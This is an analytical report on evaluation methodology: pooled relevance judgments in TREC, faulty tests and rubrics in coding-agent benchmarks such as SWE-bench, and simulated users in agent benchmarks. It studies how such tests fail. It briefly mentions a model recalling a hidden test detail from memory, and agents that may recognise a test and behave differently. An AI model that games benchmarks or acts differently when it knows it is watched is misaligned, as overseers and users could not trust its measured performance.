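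Adaptive selection does not always fail. In 2019 and 2020 the Deep Learning track started from pools of each run's top ten results. A program then learned from the judgments so far and suggested which document was most likely to be relevant. The leave-out-uniques test does not work here, since the program might have suggested a team's unique documents even if the team had not taken part. Researchers can instead leave a team out and repeat the whole selection. Voorhees reports only one tau below 0.92 in 5,760 such tests on three collections, but describes the track's collections as only "probably" reusable.

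### What the remedies cost

Organisers who can't judge everything can change the measure, sample the documents differently or pay for new judgments. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, introduced a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For each relevant document r, it counts how many documents that assessors judged not relevant appear above r:

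bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − number of judged non-relevant documents above r / R),

where R is the number of known relevant documents. The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved, and the count stops at R.

In the earlier example R is 2. System C returned documents 3, 4 and 1, of which assessors had judged only document 1. No judged non-relevant document ranks above document 1, so it contributes 1. The other relevant document contributes 0 because C did not return it, so C's bpref is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This is much higher than its average precision of 0.17 because documents 3 and 4 no longer lower its score. They don't raise it either, and C is still last, behind A at 1.0 and B at 0.75.

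Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random, and they say they assume the remaining ones are fair. Bpref helps much less when the missing judgments concern one kind of document. On the terabyte collections, which are probably biased, bpref and average precision ranked the systems almost identically, so their agreement was not evidence that the judgments were complete. Early bpref software also contained an error, and Buckley warns in *bpref bug* that it may have more effect when a run contains few judged documents.

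Inferred average precision estimates what the score would have been if assessors had judged the whole pool. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, start by drawing a random sample of the pool for assessors to judge. For a relevant document at rank k, the program then estimates the precision at that rank as

For a relevant document at rank k, the expected precision at that rank is 1/k + (k − 1)/k × (share of the documents above it that are in the pool) × (share of the judged ones above it that are relevant).

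Suppose a relevant document is at rank 5 and all four documents above it are in the pool. Assessors have judged two of the four and found one relevant. The estimate is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.6. The program averages these estimates over the relevant documents, counting zero for any that the system missed. (It also makes a small correction for cases where nobody has judged any document above rank k.)

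Yilmaz and Aslam tried this on TREC-8. The table compares both measures with the average precision from all the judgments.

| Judgments kept | Tau, inferred | Tau, bpref | Typical error, inferred | Typical error, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Inferred average precision gives much more accurate scores than bpref, but only slightly better rankings. It still treats every document outside the pool as not relevant, so documents 3 and 4 in the example would count against C.

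Sampling helps new systems mainly because it makes a deeper pool practical. In stratified sampling, organisers judge a large share of the top-ranked documents and a smaller share further down. For a single run, judging all of the top 10 and a tenth of ranks 11 to 200 takes 29 judgments instead of 200. The resulting scores are noisier because each judged document in the lower group represents ten, so sampling one relevant document by chance can noticeably change a score. Voorhees says that the quality of the estimates varies widely with the exact sampling strategy and describes the resulting collections as fair but possibly less reusable.

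Fresh judging is the only remedy that gives a new system credit for relevant documents nobody had judged. TREC-8 needed only 3,842 extra judgments, about 4 per cent of the original number, because assessors had already judged most of what the new systems returned. A collection where they had not would need far more. Judging only the new system's documents would favour that system, since other systems may also have returned unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues therefore added the 52 old runs to their pool and did not tell assessors which system had found a document. The original assessors were no longer available, so the team asked the new ones to study the old judgments before starting.

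New judgments can change a system's rank considerably when there were few to begin with. The first round of TREC-COVID had 143 runs and about 8,500 judgments. After the second round brought the total to about 20,000, Voorhees rescored the first-round runs. Tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.95 for both mean average precision and precision in the top five, but one run moved 33 places on the second measure.

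A researcher with no money for assessors can at least check how many of a new system's top results are unjudged. In the example, two of C's three results are unjudged, so its precision is between 1/3 and 1, and the pooled key cannot show whether C is worse than A. But the score may still be fair even when many results are unjudged, since 96 per cent of the newly judged documents in the TREC-8 experiment were not relevant.

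## Do fixed tests and rubrics for agents reject good work or pass bad work?

Fixed tests and rubrics do both. When designers write an agent benchmark's answer key from a few solutions they already know, a correct solution of another kind can fail, as a relevant document outside the pool can be counted as irrelevant in a search evaluation. The key can also pass bad work, because the designers check only for mistakes they thought of. This seldom happens with a pooled search key, since an assessor has read every document marked relevant.

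### Keys written from known solutions

Software benchmarks usually rely on unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own patch, along with older tests for features that should still work.

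The developers' solution, or reference patch, is in effect a pool with one contributor. Other good solutions are common. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program.

A rubric can have the same problem. Suppose people write a rubric for market studies after reading reports by three existing models. If all three reports compare competitors' prices, the rubric will probably require a price comparison. A later agent that estimates demand from shipping records might give the client better advice but earn no points for it.

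The third form is a list of "nuggets", single facts that a complete answer should contain. TREC's question-answering tracks introduced them. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that they are more robust than matching text, because an answer gets credit for a fact regardless of wording. But somebody has to choose the facts, and recent TREC tracks take them from pooled documents.

In the 2025 RAGTIME track, systems wrote reports from news stories in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers pooled the top three documents cited for each sentence of a report and the top three from each search run. Assessors marked useful facts in these documents and turned them into questions that a good report should answer, 16 per request on average. In an earlier practice round, language models wrote 146 questions per request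 from the marked passages. A system's coverage score therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions.

TREC's Retrieval Augmented Generation track automated more of this work. Several language models extracted nuggets from documents rated at least "related" and labelled each one "vital" or "okay", and NIST's assessors edited the lists for some of the scoring. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that the assessors only had time to judge documents from each group's three highest-priority search runs. Lists based on those judgments could not include facts that appeared only in documents from other runs.

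When the nugget list omits a useful fact, a system that includes it gets no credit and has less room for facts that are on the list, because answers have a length limit. The limit was 400 words in that track and 2,000 characters for RAGTIME's short reports. A system that uses a third of its space on true and useful facts that aren't on the list can score only with the other two thirds. In RAGTIME, no system covered more than about 23 per cent of the nuggets by the assessors' count. Part of the reason is a strict rule that the cited documents must fully support a sentence before it earns credit, but we can't tell from the score how much of the remaining text was good material that nobody had listed.

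Language models now write many of the lists. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) looked for a public benchmark of this type whose nuggets people had written without a model's help, and found only one. If the same model writes both the list and an answer, it may well choose the same facts for both. Lists can also inherit the limits of existing answers. For *Still Fresh?* (2026), GPT-4o drew the nuggets from questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, so they favour the solutions people there had suggested.

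### Good work rejected

The best-known measurements concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

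The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the reference patch that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One of these descriptions covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

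Wu and colleagues warn against applying the 59.4 per cent to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. But if the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, close to the 83.6 per cent that an agent would get by solving all the other tasks.

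Three engineers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. An overly narrow test is hard to spot when read next to the one solution it was written for, and much easier to spot once a different solution fails. Narrow tests also reward agents that remember the reference patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the name of an unstated parameter from the software's release notes.

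OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34 per cent of the 731. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

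Some of these faults make a task easier to pass. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete work pass. The other broken tasks, about 25 per cent of the benchmark, cannot all have been impossible, because the best model scored 80.3 per cent. Either some models guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the reviewers were too harsh on some tasks.

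Benchmarks differ a good deal in how reliable their tests are. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model, with human review, to check official tests before building on them. It kept 63 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 93 per cent in SWE-bench Multilingual and 97 per cent in DeepSWE.

### Bad work passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with reviews of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could accept into its code without further work.

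Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include no mergeable patches about 6 per cent of the time.

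The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, and asked them to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write.

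About 56 per cent of the models' attempts passed the benchmark's tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 21 per cent, a gap of 35 points. METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, and even among these the maintainers approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the models' merge rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 31 per cent and narrows the gap to 24 points.

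That correction is uncertain, because with 47 patches the human rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent. Over that range the gap would be about 18 to 30 points, which is still large.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the code was of poor quality, it broke something else, or it didn't solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. More of their complaints about Claude Opus 4 were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

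Unit tests are not meant to catch bad style, so part of the gap comes from readers who take a test score to mean "ready to use". METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise. The rejections for broken or ineffective code count more against the benchmark, because the tests are supposed to establish that the code works.

Other researchers have looked for such failures by adding tests. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a charting package that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a wrong patch passed the official test, which covers only the case where both columns have missing values.

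Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for gaps like this across all of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for affected lines of code that the existing tests didn't reach. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the tests, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20 per cent) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

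Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75 per cent of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8 per cent of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Differences in the agents and the extra tests could explain much of the spread.

Stronger tests can also reject good work, particularly when their author has seen the reference patch. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before counting rejections.

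Some cases remain borderline. One task asks for a change in how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. 25 patches that omit this step pass the original test but fail the new one, which tries passwords that aren't text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text. A reviewer who thought nobody would use a numeric password might have accepted them.

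It is often unclear whether a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, PatchDiff, in which a program compared 877 passing patches with the reference solutions and flagged 260 that behaved differently on some input. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. By choosing a reference solution, a benchmark can give a clear verdict on such patches even if nobody has settled what the right behaviour is.

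METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found good work for only one issue. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR looked at a small and not quite random set of failures. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues with good work among the failed patches could be as high as 19 per cent. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than the tests and would have merged only about 37 per cent of the agents' passing patches, so a working patch that failed because of a narrow test could easily have failed their review too.

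### Leaving out one agent's criteria

The leave-out-uniques test measures how much a search system gains from having its own documents judged. Organisers can adapt it to rubrics by recording, as they draft, which agents' outputs suggested each criterion. They then remove the criteria that only one agent's outputs suggested and score all the agents again. The result estimates how that agent would have scored if it had been entered after the rubric was finished.

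The numbers in this example are invented. The organisers read reports by agents A, B and C and write ten criteria, each worth one point.

| Where the criteria came from | Number | A meets | B meets | C meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself, or more than one report | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A's report | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B's report | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

On the full rubric, A and B tie for first with 60 per cent, and C is last with 50 per cent. Removing the three criteria that only A suggested leaves seven. B meets six of them (86 per cent), C four (57 per cent) and A three (43 per cent), so A falls from joint first to last. Removing B's two criteria instead leaves eight. A meets six of them (75 per cent), C five (63 per cent) and B four (50 per cent), so B falls to last.

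Leaving C out changes nothing, because no criterion came from its report alone. C is already an outsider under the full rubric, and it beats each of the other two when they are treated as outsiders too. The organisers should compare ranks rather than raw scores, because removing criteria changes the total for everyone.

A big fall means that an equally perceptive newcomer, whose best points are not on the list, would get much less credit than A did. It doesn't prove that A's score was undeserved, because A alone may have noticed a legal deadline that every good report should mention. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses a related count for search. It leaves out a team's runs and counts how many of the documents they returned would have gone unjudged, and how many of those were relevant. For A, the equivalent figure is three of the six criteria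 it met.

The method also works for nuggets if the organisers record which runs supplied the document behind each fact. They should leave out a whole team at a time, as in the stricter version for search, because Lawrie and colleagues found that a team's RAGTIME runs tended to cite much the same documents. For agents, it may make sense to leave out all those built on the same language model together.

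Deleting criteria probably exaggerates the fall, because the rubric's authors might have thought of some of A's criteria anyway. In a better version, other people draft a rubric without seeing A's work, but then someone must judge all the outputs again. The TREC Auto-Judge organisers have asked whether existing human judgments can be refitted to new nugget lists, which would make this much less work.

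Unit tests need a different version of this test, because only the developer who wrote the reference patch contributed to them. An engineer who hasn't seen that patch can write a second solution, and other engineers can confirm that it meets the description. If this solution fails the official tests, those tests are too narrow. Both versions, like the original test, miss any approach that all the contributors overlooked.

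### Can faulty tests still rank agents correctly?

Fixed tests cost almost nothing to run on a new agent, they normally give the same verdict every time, and anyone can check the result. Their defenders can also cite TREC's stable rankings to argue that if faulty tests hurt all agents about equally, the agents will still be ranked correctly even though their scores are wrong.

The evidence is mixed. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the 30 agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leader's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.82. That typically corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.63, far below the usual agreement threshold of about 0.9.

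This comparison makes the tests look slightly worse than they are, because all 30 agents came from the top of the leaderboard, while TREC's rankings include weak systems that stay near the bottom whichever answer key is used. The five leaders had been only 2.4 points apart, and with 500 tasks each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the original tests had not reliably separated them.

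More worryingly, the ranking of models in METR's data changed when maintainers' decisions replaced the tests. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete half the time. Under the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 50 minutes, GPT-5 second with 39, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet last with 4. Under the maintainers' decisions, Sonnet 4.5 was still first with 8 minutes, but GPT-5 tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable, but GPT-5's fall fits its weaker code quality. The tests could not detect that fault, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not average it out.

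Faulty tests distort a ranking when their errors affect some agents more than others. In another invented example, two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests wrongly pass 10 of each agent's 40 bad patches. Agent A writes code much like the reference patches, so the tests reject only 3 of its 60 good ones, and it scores 67. Agent B's solutions tend to differ from the reference patches, so the tests reject 12 of its good ones, and it scores 58. The agents are equally good, but A leads by 9 points, and repeating the evaluation won't remove that lead. B's score is close to the true 60 only because the 12 wrong rejections and 10 wrong passes nearly cancel out.

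I would therefore trust fixed tests to compare two versions of the same agent, or agents whose scores are far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both on the tests and in the judgment of METR's maintainers. I would trust the tests much less to choose between agents with similar scores that work in different ways, and hardly at all to estimate what share of real problems an agent can solve.

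Better tests can be inexpensive. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 tasks for roughly $1,250, or about $5 per task, not counting the work of inspecting the results. But the strengthened tests are still fixed, and may still treat two agents differently. To check, reviewers can read a random sample of each agent's failures and passes without knowing which agent produced them. In the example, they would find that about a quarter of B's 42 failures were good work, compared with 3 of A's 33.

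## Do results from fixed test sets hold when a system interacts with people?

Results from fixed test sets hold best when people can do little except read the system's output. People who can rephrase a request or correct a mistake often make up for a weaker system, so a better test-set score may not mean better results for them. A more basic problem is that an agent's behaviour affects what the person says next, so evaluators can't give every agent the same conversation.

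*PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues on evaluating telephone agents, describes two agents that look up train times. A caller asks each one for a train from Torino to Milano, and both mishear the first city. Agent A asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano. The caller says no, and A then checks each detail separately. Agent B asks what time the caller wants to leave Merano. The caller says they want to leave from Torino in the evening, which corrects the mistake and answers the question. Both agents find the 8 p.m. train, A after 23 utterances and B after 10.

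Suppose an evaluator recorded the caller's side of the conversation with A and played it to B. When B asked for a departure time, the recording would play "No", and B might fail although it had done nothing wrong. The evaluator also could not reuse judgments of A's later questions, as search campaigns reuse pooled judgments, because B never asks those questions. Judges can still compare recordings of finished attempts, as they did in BASALT, but somebody must first hold new conversations with each new agent.

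### When the searchers differ

TREC began studying this problem at its third conference, in an Interactive track where people used the search systems. Each research group recruited its own searchers, so a group with experienced librarians could beat a group with a better system but less skilled searchers.

For TREC-6, the organisers tried to correct for this with a shared control system. Searchers at each site used both the control and the site's own system, so the organisers could compare each system's gain over the control. If librarians score 0.50 with their site's system and 0.45 with the control, and students at another site score 0.40 and 0.30, the students' system has the larger gain despite its lower score. The comparison assumes that a good system helps both kinds of searcher equally.

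*Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites* (Lagergren and Over) describes an experiment with nine sites, 12 systems and six topics. *TREC-6 Interactive Track Report* (Over, 1998) reports that the choice of topic affected the results most. The systems differed significantly as a group, but no two systems differed significantly from each other, even though the nine research groups had cooperated on a careful design. Six topics were probably too few. By TREC-9 the interactive track called for at least 12 searchers and eight questions, and each site tested its own hypotheses.

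### Do better search engines help people more?

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) used the track's data to compare test-collection scores with people's success. The researchers first tried several ways of weighting words on 14 topics from earlier years. The best, a version of a method called Okapi, raised average precision by 81 per cent over a standard baseline.

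They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students, who each searched six new topics, three with each method, using the same interface. Searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. Their score was the share of the known answers that appeared in the documents they saved.

Searchers averaged 0.33 with the baseline and 0.39 with Okapi. The 18 per cent gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23) and came entirely from the Cuban sugar topic. On a topic about declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times the baseline's, but searchers did no better with Okapi.

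Hersh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of evaluation give different results. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because Okapi's advantage in average precision on the six new topics was only 17.6 per cent, almost the same as the searchers' gain. An experiment with six topics could easily miss a real improvement of that size. The mismatch on individual topics is better evidence, though only about 12 people used each method on each topic.

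In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) found that the method that scored better in batch tests also ranked relevant documents higher for the queries people typed, but users of the weaker method could find enough relevant documents further down the list. Extra relevant documents also help little when someone needs only one. Turpin and Scholer (2006) gave people result lists of very different quality and found no significant relationship between a list's average precision and the time people took to find one relevant document.

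Other researchers did find a link between systems' test scores and how well they served people. Smucker and Jethani reported in 2010 that people's performance depended strongly on precision when the interface gave them few ways to interact. In the same year, Sanderson and colleagues found that people generally preferred the results of systems that scored better on a test collection. In 2005, Allan, Carterette and Lewis found that people worked faster and made fewer errors with more accurate systems, but that improvements across a wide middle range of accuracy made no significant difference.

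The studies that found a clear link mostly measured something close to the ranking, such as which list people preferred. The link was weaker when people could work around a bad ranking, or when the measure rewarded more than the task needed. The same probably applies to agents. A traveller can correct an agent that picks the wrong departure city, so a test without a user may exaggerate the harm from that error. But a client who can't tell that a tax return is wrong won't correct it, so the test without a user may be the better guide in that case.

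### Predicting satisfaction

Walker and Litman's PARADISE is a method for combining success and cost into one score. It calculates an agent's performance as

α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

Here κ is the kappa statistic, used to measure whether the agent and the user exchanged the right information. The cᵢ measure effort, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N standardises these quantities to put them on the same scale. To find the weights α and wᵢ, researchers ask users how satisfied they were and fit a linear regression to the answers. They can then predict satisfaction for further conversations without a survey.

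In an example with invented data, the weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs. The two train calls were equally successful, but system A's call had 10 repair utterances. System B's call counts as having half of one, because the caller's correction also supplied new information. A's call scores about 0.8 and B's about 1.4. Over all the calls, A gets the information right more often, but B has the higher average score because it needs fewer repairs.

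The DARPA Communicator programme applied the method to telephone agents for booking travel. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) reports on 662 calls to nine systems in 2000 and 1,242 calls to eight systems in 2001. Users' survey answers gave a satisfaction score from 5 to 25. In 2000, most users followed set scenarios and called every system over a few days. In 2001, frequent travellers used one system each over six months, and more than half of the calls were about trips they planned to take.

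The table shows the weights. A positive number means that more of the factor went with higher satisfaction.

| Factor | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Duration of the task | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Correct speech recognition (in 2001, errors with the sign reversed) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Length of the system's turns (time in 2000, words in 2001) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| User and system talking at once | not in model | −0.15 |

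The same four factors mattered most in both years, but their relative importance changed. Task completion had the largest weight in 2000 and only the third largest in 2001, so a developer who relied on the 2000 weights would have paid too little attention to speed. The weights are also a poor guide to what would please users. For example, users were more satisfied when system turns were longer, but perhaps only because systems say more when they have found a flight to describe.

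The model explained only 38 per cent of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27 per cent in 2001. Walker and colleagues attribute the decline to more varied tasks and users. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) adds that the method does not distinguish between groups of users. The method can help developers find out what annoys users, but it is not a substitute for asking them.

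### Ratings from the public

Amazon's Alexa Prize used no scenarios. University teams built "socialbots" to chat about topics such as films and sport, and Amazon connected users of its Alexa voice assistant to one of them at random, without saying which one. Afterwards, users could rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. The goal was a rating of at least 4 and a coherent conversation lasting 20 minutes.

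*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports that ratings in the first contest had a standard deviation of 1.5, which is very large on a five-point scale. One user might give a socialbot five stars for humour while another found it ignorant. With that much variation, measuring the difference between two socialbots to within 0.1 points takes about 1,700 ratings of each. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, so it could rank the socialbots even though individual users disagreed.

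The average also depended on who was rating. It was 3.0 for all users, 2.8 for people who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice, and 2.4 for recruits whom Amazon asked to judge how engaging the conversation was. But the three groups' ratings of the socialbots correlated above 0.9, so the ranking was much more stable than the scores, as with Voorhees's assessors.

Teams can exploit user ratings even when many people provide them. In 2017, some teams added games and quizzes that raised ratings and lengthened conversations. The users' ratings were genuine, but they no longer measured the skill the contest was meant to test. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that Amazon told teams to remove these features and banned them the following year.

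Users' expectations may also have risen between contests, so during the 2018 finals Amazon sent a few users to the 2017 winner, after updating its data. All the 2018 finalists scored higher than the old winner, the best by over 5 per cent. Conversations were still short, with a median of 128 seconds at the end of the 2018 semifinals. The 2020 winner, from Emory University, averaged 3.81 against the second-placed team's 3.17, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020), but this was still below the goal of 4.

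Venkatesh and colleagues also tried to predict individual users' ratings from 60,000 conversations, but the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.35. In separate user studies, people gave several socialbots the same score but had a clear order of preference among them. This finding supports BASALT's choice to have judges compare agents directly.

### Simulated users

Few benchmark designers can test systems with a public like Alexa's. TREC's organizers have instead tried to write more flexible conversations for its conversational tracks. NIST explains that the Conversational Assistance Track added clarifying questions and suggestions in its fourth year, so that the conversation on a topic could take several paths. In its successor, iKAT, the course of a conversation depends on the user as well as earlier responses. But conversations written in advance can include only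 the replies their writers thought of.

Many agent benchmarks therefore have a language model play the user. In tau-bench, the model plays a customer with written instructions, for example to exchange an item or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to change a database. It passes if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent's replies contain any required information. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

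Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in all 165 tasks, three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, passed 63.6 per cent of the time with people and 77.8 per cent with the simulated user that produced the highest pass rate. The difference was usually smaller, but the agent passed more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did.

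Simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall.

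Changing the simulated user can change an agent's score considerably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and varied the model playing the customer. GPT-4o passed 67.0 per cent of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a developer could apparently gain several points by choosing a different model to play the customer.

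Seshadri and colleagues also had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always passed. By design, the simulated pass rate was 50 per cent overall. With participants in the United States, the pass rate was 45.2 per cent, but the human and simulated rates at each level of difficulty differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent passed 30.8 per cent of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on those it had passed in three of the five simulated runs.

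Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that passes a task 20 per cent of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in three, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have produced passes in further simulated runs too. This explanation doesn't apply to the differences between groups of people. The agent passed 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. A benchmark with one simulated customer would miss this difference.

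People playing a role also differ from real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the former, compared with 40 per cent of the latter. Someone following instructions about an imaginary order may forget a detail that they would remember about their own. The Communicator organisers reduced this problem by having travellers book real trips.

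A simulated user can also fail in a simpler way, by not following its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated customers reveal information too early, invent facts or stop before the task is finished. Such errors can change the difficulty of a task without changing how the benchmark scores it. A simulated customer that follows its instructions perfectly may still not behave like a person, so benchmark designers need to check for both problems.

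The automatic check may also fail to measure what users care about. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the attempts that tau-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. The first figure may overstate how often the check was wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent refunded the wrong card. But an agent can pass the check by correctly refusing a request and still leave the customer without what they wanted. An evaluator needs both the check and the customer's opinion, and should not average them into one number.

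### What carries over from search and translation

Rankings change less than scores when the users change, as the Alexa Prize ratings show. A shared control can help separate the system's effect on the results from that of its users. But evaluators of agents face three further difficulties that the organisers of search and translation campaigns could mostly ignore.

First, an agent's results can vary between runs. A search engine normally returns the same list each time, but an agent may pass a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. Suppose one agent has a 60 per cent chance of passing each task, while another always passes 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both have the same expected score on a single run. Over four runs, the first agent would have only a 13 per cent chance of passing any given task every time, while the second would still pass 60 per cent of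 the tasks every time. A company that needs consistent service would prefer the second agent, and can identify it only by repeating the runs.

Environments also change. Tau-bench avoids this by starting each attempt from the same database, but nobody can reset a live shopping website. Amazon had to update the 2017 socialbot's data to compare the bot fairly with its successors. Evaluators can freeze the environment, which makes it less realistic, or run the old and new agents in the same week.

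Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Relevance judgments avoid this problem because a conventional search engine cannot act on the difference between a TREC topic and a real query. An agent, however, could recognise a simulated customer who is always polite and supplies every detail in the first message. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues checked whether their agents noticed they were being tested. Replacing the simulated customer with a person would remove only some of the clues, since the shop and its orders would still be imaginary. The Alexa Prize largely avoided the problem because it tested systems in real conversations.

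Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This check is affordable, but it requires several agents. Both of the 2026 studies with human participants used a single agent for their main comparison, so they show that simulated users distort scores but not how often the distortion puts agents in the wrong order.

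## Does repeated use wear a leaderboard out?

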